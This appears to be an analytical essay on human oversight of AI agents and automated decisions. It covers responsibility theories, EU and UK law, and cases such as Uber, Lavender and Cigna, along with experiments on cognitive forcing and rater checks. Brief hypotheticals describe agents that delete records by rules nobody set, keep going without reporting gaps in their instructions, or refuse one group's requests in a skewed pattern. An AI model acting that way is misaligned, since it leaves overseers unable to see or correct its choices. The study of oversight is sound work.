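This reply is strong in the case of the customer records, because much of what the manager has never considered already has an answer. If the law requires the firm to keep its invoices for several years, the agent shouldn't delete them. Customers also have an interest in the firm not keeping personal details it no longer needs. An agent that responded to these facts would avoid many mistakes, even if the manager had no intentions about them.

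But a system that tracked only good reasons might override people. Kozlovski objects that such a system could refuse to take the gambler to the casino, which seems wrong even though the trip is a terrible idea. If the manager wanted to keep records from 1998 and the agent deleted them because it saw no good reason to keep them, we would hardly say he was in control. Veluwenkamp could reply that a person's wishes are often among the facts that count in favour of an action. This reply would deal with the gambler and the old records, but not with a manager who has no wishes on the matter.

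Veluwenkamp himself raises a different problem. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If so, we can't use the normative reasons a system tracks to determine whose reasons they are or who is responsible for what the system does. He thinks the most plausible solution is to let tracing alone determine responsibility.

### Reasons that come with a role

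Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp by connecting reasons to roles. A supervisor has a reason to make time for her students, and a member of a research institute has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential, even if neither has put it into words. Confidentiality may matter to everybody, but the member has a particular duty to protect it because of her position. If her agent tracks that duty, it is clear whose reason it is tracking. The agent can also start from such duties before she has worked out any instructions.

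Roles would help the manager too. His job probably requires him to protect customers' data, keep whatever the accounts department needs, and support the sales team. A colleague who knew only what his job was could work out that the agent should not delete customers with unpaid invoices.

But the duties of a role can conflict. Baum and colleagues give the example of a student who urgently needs help on the day the supervisor owes her funder a piece of work. The manager's duty to the sales team favours keeping the full history, while his duty to protect customers' data favours deleting what the firm no longer needs. His job doesn't rank these duties, and it probably doesn't settle whether the cutoff should be three years or five. Baum and colleagues accept that a principal has to address such conflicts explicitly. Roles also give less guidance outside work. Someone who asks an agent to tidy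 up her holiday photographs has hardly any duties that would determine which ones it should keep.

### Who is responsible when the overseer had no goal?

The manager can meet the tracing condition without having a goal. He may know exactly what the agent can delete and that people will hold him responsible, yet have no view on which records should go. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the result will be random, so she has to accept responsibility for it. A manager who knowingly leaves the choice to the agent is in much the same position. If he never noticed that his instruction left a choice open, his responsibility depends on whether he should have noticed.

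Kozlovski distinguishes three meanings of "responsible". A person is *accountable* for an action if it is appropriate to blame or praise her for it, and *answerable* if she can explain or justify it. The action is *attributable* to her if it expresses her own values. The manager could be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose he approved deleting the records of every customer who had bought nothing for three years. He may be accountable if he had enough information to see that this would do harm. If a customer asks why her history is gone, he can perhaps show that deleting it was acceptable, but not why the limit was three years rather than five. The limit also hardly expresses his values, because he had no view on it.

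An explanation from the system may not help its overseer justify the choice. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. That is a reason to choose the banana, but it doesn't explain why creaminess should count for more than the pear's sweetness. This hardly matters for dessert, but suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one of two patients when the reasons don't favour either over the other. The doctor can't justify this by citing the chosen patient's age, because other facts favour the other patient. The doctor would need to know what trade-offs the designers had built into the system.

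Kozlovski also worries that people may be less likely to contest a recommendation when they can see that several options are reasonable. Designers could have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but the system would be much less useful if these cases were common.

Baum and colleagues argue for *strict moral answerability*. If an agent causes harm of a kind that the principal's role required her to guard against, she owes an explanation because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This holds even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the harm, and it doesn't make her blameworthy. She may *justify* what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or *excuse* it by admitting a fault but showing that blaming her would be unfair.

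The manager had such an opportunity before he gave the agent its task. If he says he never thought about what "tidy" meant, he admits a fault, which is excused only if nobody could reasonably have expected him to think about it. The agent's provider may also owe an explanation if its software failed to follow the manager's instructions. Baum and colleagues hold that this would not reduce what the manager owes, because each party can be fully answerable for the same harm.

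It would be less fair to treat an overseer this way if they were not the principal. Suppose the firm gives a clerk the power to refuse deletions but has never decided which records it wants to keep. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system. EPIC, a community of ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

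The clerk is an unusual example because she can stop any deletion, but she has no authority to decide what the database is for. If the firm blames her for approving the wrong deletion, it blames her for failing to apply a standard that its managers never set. The manager has a weaker excuse because he was responsible for setting the standard.

### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

People's sense of responsibility may not match how much control they had. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

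In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six actions, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so there is no clear sign that people with one action blamed the developer instead.

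The group with one action also made the best decisions, but until the last situation the AI system had left them only the correct action. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not detectably change accuracy. Participants could always reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

None of the participants could have prevented the final crash. Those with several actions to choose from felt more responsible for it only because they seemed to have a choice. Tracing requires somebody to recognise their own responsibility, but a designer could encourage that feeling by adding a second, useless button. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they think do not make oversight effective or morally responsible.

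The participants all knew they were trying to keep the drone from crashing, so the experiment shows how people feel when they lack options rather than a goal. Researchers could adapt it by offering one action that saves the drone and another that saves its cargo, and telling only half the participants which matters more. If the other half felt just as responsible for the loss, then feeling responsible would be poor evidence that an overseer had known what she wanted.

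## Does the law require reviewers to know what they are looking for?

A firm can have legal reasons to have a person review its software's decisions even if the reviewer never changes any. European and British data protection law applies stricter rules to important decisions about people when no human was meaningfully involved, and the EU AI Act will require human oversight of some systems. These laws describe the powers and knowledge a reviewer needs, but give little guidance on what to reject.

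### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets extra rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

The article does not apply yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

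The postponement left the wording of Article 14 alone, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that marks the 2026 amendments. The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, and Sterz and colleagues compared an almost final version of the list with their four conditions of effective oversight:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it supports |
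|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power and self-control |
| Stop the system | Causal power and self-control |

Fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent" in the Act, which regulates what people do rather than why. Sterz and colleagues see two indirect links. Automation bias may weaken an overseer's intention to do the job properly, and the Act's large penalties give companies a reason to comply.

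Penalties can make an employer care about oversight, but a recruiter still needs a criterion for deciding which rankings to overturn. Holding overseers accountable for their decisions could even make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to file a report after overriding a system may leave a bad output alone because she has no good explanation for changing it. Overseers without a criterion would often lack such an explanation.

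Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is enough for some decisions. A recruiter who knows she is there to prevent discrimination can reject a ranking that marks women down for being women, but knowing this doesn't help her decide whether five years' experience should outrank a better test score. One law covering hospitals, banks and employers could hardly settle such questions itself, but it doesn't require the employer to settle them either.

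The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. These reviewers know what they are looking for, because they only have to decide whether the match is the right person. A second reviewer would help much less with the manager's customer records, since two people who have no view on old customers may both approve the same list.

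Elsewhere, courts will have to decide what "effective" oversight means. Sterz and colleagues expected technical standards to help but doubted that Article 14 gave the people writing them enough guidance. Lawmakers have also relaxed a related duty. Organisations that provide or use AI systems once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must support the development of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level.

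### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A company can also avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to do so cheaply.

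In 2019 the ICO, then the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of its European counterparts. Under this guidance, reviewers must have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and their involvement can't be a token gesture. They must also weigh the recommendation, consider all the input data and take additional factors into account.

A lawyer could argue that the guidance already demands a criterion, since nobody can weigh up a recommendation without some idea of what counts for or against it. That reading seems reasonable, but the guidance does not require companies to show that their reviewers have a criterion, so a reviewer could read everything, think hard and still make up her standard as she went along.

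The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection when one company calculates the score and another acts on it.

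Under the SCHUFA judgment, a decision still counts as automated if a score largely determines it, even if a person has the final say. The test is how much the decision depends on the score, so it doesn't require a loan officer to have her own standard for who deserves a loan. An officer without one will often rely on the score because she has little else to go on, but she could reduce that reliance by approving some low-scoring applicants at random.

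The EDPS takes a similar view in its practical advice, which it does not offer as legal interpretation. It considers a process automated in effect if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It therefore recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

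### The UK's test of "meaningful human involvement"

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The provision came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

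The same Act requires much less of the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could veto decisions would satisfy that rule even if she never looked at a case. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she needs only causal power.

For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

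- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how she was involved. The training covers the system but not what a good decision would be.

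The ICO comes closer to the idea of a criterion when it explains what isn't an automated decision. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and software then rejects the others, the shop has made the decision and the software only applies it. A clear enough rule can therefore make a decision human even if nobody reviews the individual case. But designing a system that evaluates people does not count as involvement in its later decisions. If the manager had told his agent to delete everyone who last bought something before 2015, the deletions would be his decision in this sense, whereas telling it to "tidy up" would leave the agent to evaluate the customers.

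This guidance is still a draft. It will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the Information Commission's Office, still listed the office's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

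The three sets of rules ask for much the same things:

| | EU AI Act | GDPR guidance | UK draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To override or stop the system | To go against the recommendation | To change the decision |
| Competence | Competence and training | Competence | Training and qualifications |
| Information | The system's limits and output | All input data and other factors | The data and factors behind the decision |
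| Time | No minimum | No minimum | Before the decision takes effect, but no minimum |
| Criterion | A general aim of reducing risk | None stated | None stated |

Most everyday work with AI agents falls outside all three. Deleting an old customer's record rarely affects her legal rights or anything similarly important, and an AI office assistant is not usually a high-risk system.

### Job applicants and Uber drivers

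The ICO also examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates themselves. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In one case study, software labelled candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of them, but she concentrated on the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that she had rubber-stamped those rejections, which made them solely automated. Hiring for a single vacancy could therefore involve human decisions about strong candidates and solely automated decisions about weak ones.

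The manager in this case study mainly failed to give red candidates enough attention. Another manager might read every red candidate's answers carefully without knowing what the job requires, and reject them all because nothing changes her mind. She would seem to meet the ICO's criteria. The employers had chosen which qualities the software should reward, such as adaptability, but a manager who adopts the software's weighting because she has none of her own adds little to its assessment.

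Courts have also examined companies' claims that people were involved in a decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after deciding that they had committed fraud, and that the drivers lost a lot of income. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the drivers argued no human had been meaningfully involved. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found on the facts that these reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound (2023).

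A more recent Uber case involves decisions that no one reviewed. In October 2026, the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced that the Dutch data protection authority had fined the company for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice but is appealing the fine.

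### Twenty seconds for a military target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. A woman on the list had to be a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. According to the report, officers didn't have to examine the intelligence behind Lavender's choice, although the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

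The AI Act does not cover military systems, but the law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. The army disputed the report, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law.

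If the report is right, these reviewers had a criterion that they could have stated beforehand and would have applied the same way a week later. It was a poor substitute for the legal question, though, because it would catch the mistake if the system flagged a woman, but not if it flagged a male civilian who shared a militant's name. A rule requiring reviewers to have *some* criterion would therefore not have been enough, since the criterion also has to fit the purpose of the review.

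### Health insurance claims in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The company's software had flagged these claims because the diagnosis was not one Cigna accepted for the treatment. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

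Many US states require a doctor to be involved when an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds. Regulators told the reporters they expected doctors to examine records and use their expertise. Cigna objected that the process used simple sorting software, not AI, that it sped up payment for common and fairly cheap services, and that it did not deny anyone care because it ran after patients had been treated. Patients later sued the company.

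A doctor's review is supposed to catch patients for whom the general rule is wrong. Cigna's doctors apparently applied no criterion for making exceptions to the software's clear rule for sorting claims. Cigna could say that people had set that rule in advance, much like the shop that decides which cards to accept, but this would not show that the doctors checked for exceptions.

### Does required oversight make flawed systems look safe?

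The legal scholar Ben Green argues that such failures are a reason to distrust oversight requirements themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. He argues that there is little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

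Green's first argument is mainly about reviewers' ability. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed, because people in some studies have caught automated systems' errors and researchers are learning what helps them do so. They warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. But even a highly capable reviewer can give false reassurance if nobody has decided what the system should do.

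Another reply is that people can contest a decision with a human reviewer. A rejected applicant can explain why her career break should not count against her, and the reviewer may have to think about career breaks for the first time. When a solely automated decision significantly affects someone, UK law requires the organisation to tell them about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

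However, these safeguards don't apply if a human was already meaningfully involved. An employer who passes off a glance as a review therefore deprives applicants of a right they would have had if the employer had admitted that software rejected them. This supports Green's worry that nominal oversight can be worse than none. By contrast, the ICO's finding about the red candidates would entitle them to the safeguards.

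Regulators could also make the duties testable. Data Protection Report (2019) explains that the ICO proposed that organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because frequent agreement proves little by itself. Time records would have exposed the 1.2-second denials, and written reasons might reveal a reviewer who only repeats the score. But the choice blindness experiments suggest that such reasons are weak evidence that a reviewer had a standard.

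Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it. This would do more than the current rules to expose a missing criterion, because an agency has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

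## What helps overseers form clear intentions and keep to them?

Someone who delegates work to an AI agent can settle part of what she wants in advance by writing down what the agent is for and when it should stop. Other remedies come later, while people review the agent's work or rate outputs. Researchers designed most of these later remedies to make people rely less on AI, so even the ones that achieve this may not help people decide what they want.

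### A written agenda

Baum and colleagues call such a document a *normative agenda*. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while checking only the overall results may come too late to prevent harm. Their main example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of items an hour for the leader of a research group. An agenda has four kinds of content, and hers might look like this:

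- **Purposes:** Keep my correspondence moving and protect time for research.
- **Limits:** You may decline meetings, but you may not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- **Considerations:** Where no rule settles a case, remember that I supervise students and owe my funder a report.
- **Conditions for handing back:** Ask me if a request is of a new kind, if the stakes are high, or if your refusals start to form a pattern.

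The principal then works in cycles. She writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on simulated cases, and lets the agent run. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. In some inspections she reviews a day's work, and in others she looks for patterns over months.

The leader needs the longer inspections to catch problems like the students who couldn't get a meeting. Students tend to ask at short notice, when she has already promised the time to journalists or collaborators, so the agent has a sound reason for each refusal. Suppose that in one month it refuses 24 of 40 requests from students and 16 of 160 from everyone else. If she checks five refusals at random, she will see about three students turned away because she was busy, and nothing will look wrong. To see the problem, she would have to compare the refusal rates, which are 60% for students and 10% for everyone else.

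The leader will see those rates only if the agent's report groups requests by sender. A report grouped by weekday could hide the problem. So somebody has to choose what to count before she knows what she cares about, and that choice affects which of her commitments she discovers.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the process can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer for it |
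|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something the principal's role required | The principal |
| Translation | The software can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the records properly, or the records are unreadable | The principal, or the provider if the records are at fault |

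An unclear intention mainly causes specification failures, which better software would not fix. But if a leader's students were neglected, her agenda was not necessarily at fault, because the agent may have ignored a clear instruction.

Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument for the proposal but have not tested it on users. Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt, since people who could set standing permission rules mostly put off deciding. Her rules were four broad settings with no purposes or inspections, so they were much less detailed than an agenda. Her result still suggests that giving people a way to record a decision isn't enough to make them decide.

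Agendas and inspection records can also create an illusion of control, since they look the same whether or not anyone takes them seriously. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework can't prevent this, but they think it makes the pretence easier to spot. For example, an agenda that includes reasons differs from a compliance checklist. A firm could test for the illusion by changing one line in a trial copy of the agenda and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. This would show whether the agent follows the agenda, but not whether anyone reads the records.

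### Does writing an agenda require the clarity that is missing?

Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda has to be articulated but need not be complete, so even the manager who never decided what "tidy" means can begin one. She writes down what she can, starting with the duties of her role, and uses the cases that come up to find what is missing.

This works only if somebody notices the gap. Suppose the manager writes only "keep customers with unpaid invoices", and the agent reaches a customer who paid in full and last bought anything three years ago. If the agent reports that the agenda doesn't cover her, he learns he has a decision to make. If it picks a rule and carries on, he sees a smaller database but not the gap in his agenda. In the benchmarks on underspecified tasks, agents mostly carried on.

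The reply therefore works only if the agent can recognise when its agenda doesn't settle a case. With a short agenda, such cases would come up constantly at first, and the manager would be back to answering one prompt after another. The agent could interrupt less often by grouping similar cases, for example by asking once about everyone who last bought something between two and five years ago.

Overseers who find a gap in their goals may also be unable to fill it. The research-group leader recognised a commitment to mentoring that she already had, but the manager may look at the open cases and still have no view. Baum and colleagues allow for this, and say that a good agenda should show which questions its author is holding open. An agenda can't supply a missing goal, so the circularity objection is correct on that point. But having to write an agenda and getting the open cases back makes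 a manager less likely to overlook that the goal is missing.

### When a written rule hardens a guess

If the agenda has a space for an age limit, the manager may type "three years" just to fill it. The agent then applies that limit to thousands of records. At the next inspection, he may check whether the agent kept to the limit without ever asking whether three years was sensible.

People can become attached to such guesses, so the cycle of revision may not catch them. The students who priced a keyboard after thinking about their social security numbers gave fairly consistent prices around an arbitrary starting point. In the choice blindness experiments, people who had defended a choice they never made became more likely to make that choice later. Nobody has measured whether this happens with agendas.

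The manager could write "three years (a guess, review in March)" and tell the agent to archive old records until the review. Archiving probably matters more than labeling the rule a guess, because the label won't restore records the agent has already deleted.

A fixed rule has advantages even when it is arbitrary. The manager's decisions no longer depend on how the agent words each request, and customers can learn the rule and object to it. If three years and five years are equally defensible, somebody still has to pick one. Turning an arbitrary choice into a fixed rule is most worrying when the rule affects people who had no say in it, or when its effects are permanent.

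### Reviewing plans and answering questions

During the work, an agent can ask its overseer to approve a plan instead of each action. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, but people can still approve a plan as carelessly as a command.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions make people review plans more carefully. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. After a first look, one group only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to say what the AI system had assumed when it chose a particular step. A third picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it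 failed or changed, and a fourth answered both kinds of question.

People who considered assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than those who considered a failed step, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. But neither question made a significant difference compared with clicking "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than no question (an odds ratio of 0.45). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either question helps.

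Asking about assumptions might still help an undecided overseer. If the manager has to say what the agent's plan assumes, he may notice that it treats three-year-old records as useless and realise that he never decided they were. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers had set the participants' goals.

An agent can also ask questions itself, but the benchmarks for clarifying questions assume that the user has an answer. An undecided user would probably find "What do you mean by tidy?" harder to answer than a choice between two real customers, one who spent a lot long ago and one who spent a little last month. "I haven't decided" should be an acceptable answer, and the agent should then leave both records alone. But whoever picks the examples influences the rule the user arrives at.

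### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the manager writes down which customers he would keep before he sees the agent's list, the list can't influence his first answer. This is *cognitive forcing*, a family of designs that interrupt people to make them think before accepting an AI system's answer.

In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues compared three cognitive forcing designs with two simple kinds of AI explanation. The cognitive forcing designs reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Ghosh and colleagues call this trade-off a central challenge for the method, and add that too much disruption can increase mental effort, hurt performance or reduce trust.

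Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in *need for cognition*, the tendency to think hard even when not required to. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also notes that people high in this trait benefit more from cognitive forcing. The method may therefore help least with the overseers most inclined to rubber-stamp AI recommendations.

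Gentler versions have not clearly done better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who reflected on their own confidence did not become much better at telling when to follow the AI system. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Giving people part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked even better.

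A first answer may also offer little protection to someone who is unsure of it. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI system's answer. Across 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the two answers differed, people with the lowest confidence switched to the AI system's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest.

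That analysis was small and exploratory, and someone who knows little about a question is often right to switch. But an overseer without a criterion will usually start with low confidence, so he will probably switch to the AI system's answer. The record of his first answer would at least show that he had switched.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure that keeps such records. The software hides the AI system's output until an accountant has entered an estimate, the main evidence for it, and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people stick to a wrong first estimate, and it warns that "an initial position is not ground truth". Forcing an undecided manager to enter an estimate could make him commit to a guess, just as an agenda can, so he should be able to record that he has no view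 yet.

### Checks on ratings

Raters face a smaller version of the same problem, because an interface that always requires a choice makes them give one even when they have no clear preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the rating task.

The cheapest way to check whether raters are consistent is to have them rate some items twice. Raters should see at least 20 other items before a repeat, so that they don't just recall their first answer, and each rater needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate. In one example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250.

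Repeating comparisons makes it easy to spot a rater who answers entirely at random. A rater who tosses a coin for every comparison has only about a 2% chance of giving the same answer on 15 or more of 20 repeats. It is harder to spot an ordinary rater who lacks opinions on some topics. If she has no view on a quarter of the comparisons but always repeats her answers on the rest, she will match about 17.5 of 20 answers on average, much like a careful rater who makes a few slips. Removing her would also discard the ratings that reflect her views.

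Reworded items test whether a rating depends on phrasing. The two versions must mean the same thing, so "Is this response accurate?" can't be paired with "Is this response accurate and complete?" Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing the versions to different raters, which requires no extra ratings. They estimate that an expert could write 1,000 pairs in two to four hours. That allows at most 14 seconds per pair, which seems optimistic when a single added word can change the meaning.

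A developer could also let raters say they have no preference. Survey answers shift a good deal when people can choose "don't know", so some recorded preferences would probably disappear. "Equally good" and "no opinion" would be better as separate options, because only the first is a judgment about the responses. But a tired rater can use either to avoid thinking about a hard comparison.

Raters could take longer and write down what matters before they choose. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved people's accuracy at predicting diabetes. Predictions about diabetes can be right or wrong, but a rater who reflects on two sympathetic replies might be discovering a preference they already had or forming a new one.

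So far, the evidence for these checks comes from the ratings, not from models trained on them. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or down-weighting ratings would produce a better reward model. The gain in accuracy could be small, since reversing a tenth of the labels did little harm in Wu's tests. Developers might gain more by learning which questions their raters have no opinion on, because they could then decide those questions openly.

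### Who sets the criterion in an organisation?

Employees who review an AI system's decisions often can't settle what the system is for just by thinking about it. The EDPS recommends that organisations tell reviewers the objective of their task and which mistakes matter more. For example, a bank may want reviewers to watch for legitimate payments that its software has flagged as fraud, while a hospital may worry more about missed cancers. If a task has no clear right answer, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, reviewers need guidance on what makes a decision good.

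Someone has to write that guidance. Langer and colleagues report that specialists at the Dagstuhl seminar listed clear roles and duties among the conditions that support oversight. One of those duties could be setting the criterion. A firm might make the head of sales responsible for deciding which customer records to keep, and let the clerk who reviews deletions send her any unsettled case. If the clerk keeps sending the same kind of case, the firm knows what it hasn't decided. This arrangement would also make it harder to blame the clerk for a choice nobody had made.

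A named person can still set a bad criterion, and reviewers may follow the company's interests whatever the guidance says. The EDPS cites experiments with hiring and lending professionals in which some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. Clear guidance on fairness may achieve little if managers reward something else.

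The people a decision affects can often see what the guidance has left out. The EDPS recommends giving them simple ways to report errors and appeal. A student who has failed three times to get a meeting knows something is wrong before her supervisor checks any records. But to report it, she has to know that an AI agent refused her and feel able to complain about someone who will mark her thesis.

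### Planted cases and second reviewers

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals. The screener learns immediately whether she caught or missed the weapon. The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, because attention fades when real errors are rare. The organisation can also learn from the results what share of bad cases its reviewers catch. It can't learn this from how often reviewers agree with the system. For example, in 95% of cases, Spanish police followed a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, but that rate doesn't show what share of the tool's errors they caught.

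A planted test case needs a known answer. Everyone agrees that a screener should stop a gun, but a firm can't plant a wrongful customer deletion until it has decided which deletions are wrong. Writing the test cases may therefore be as useful as running them, because if managers can't agree on the right answer to a case, they have found a gap in the criterion before testing any reviewers.

For questions the firm hasn't settled, it could give the same real cases to two reviewers. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". A second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answers. Separate decisions are better for finding a missing criterion, because a reviewer with no view can easily go along with a colleague.

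The firm should judge the result by whether the reviewers refuse the same requests, not by how often they agree overall. Two people who each refuse 3% of requests at random will still agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), because they approve nearly everything. Out of 1,000 requests, each will refuse about 30, but by chance they will both refuse only about one. If they both refuse the same 20, they probably share a standard, although both may have picked it up from the same software.
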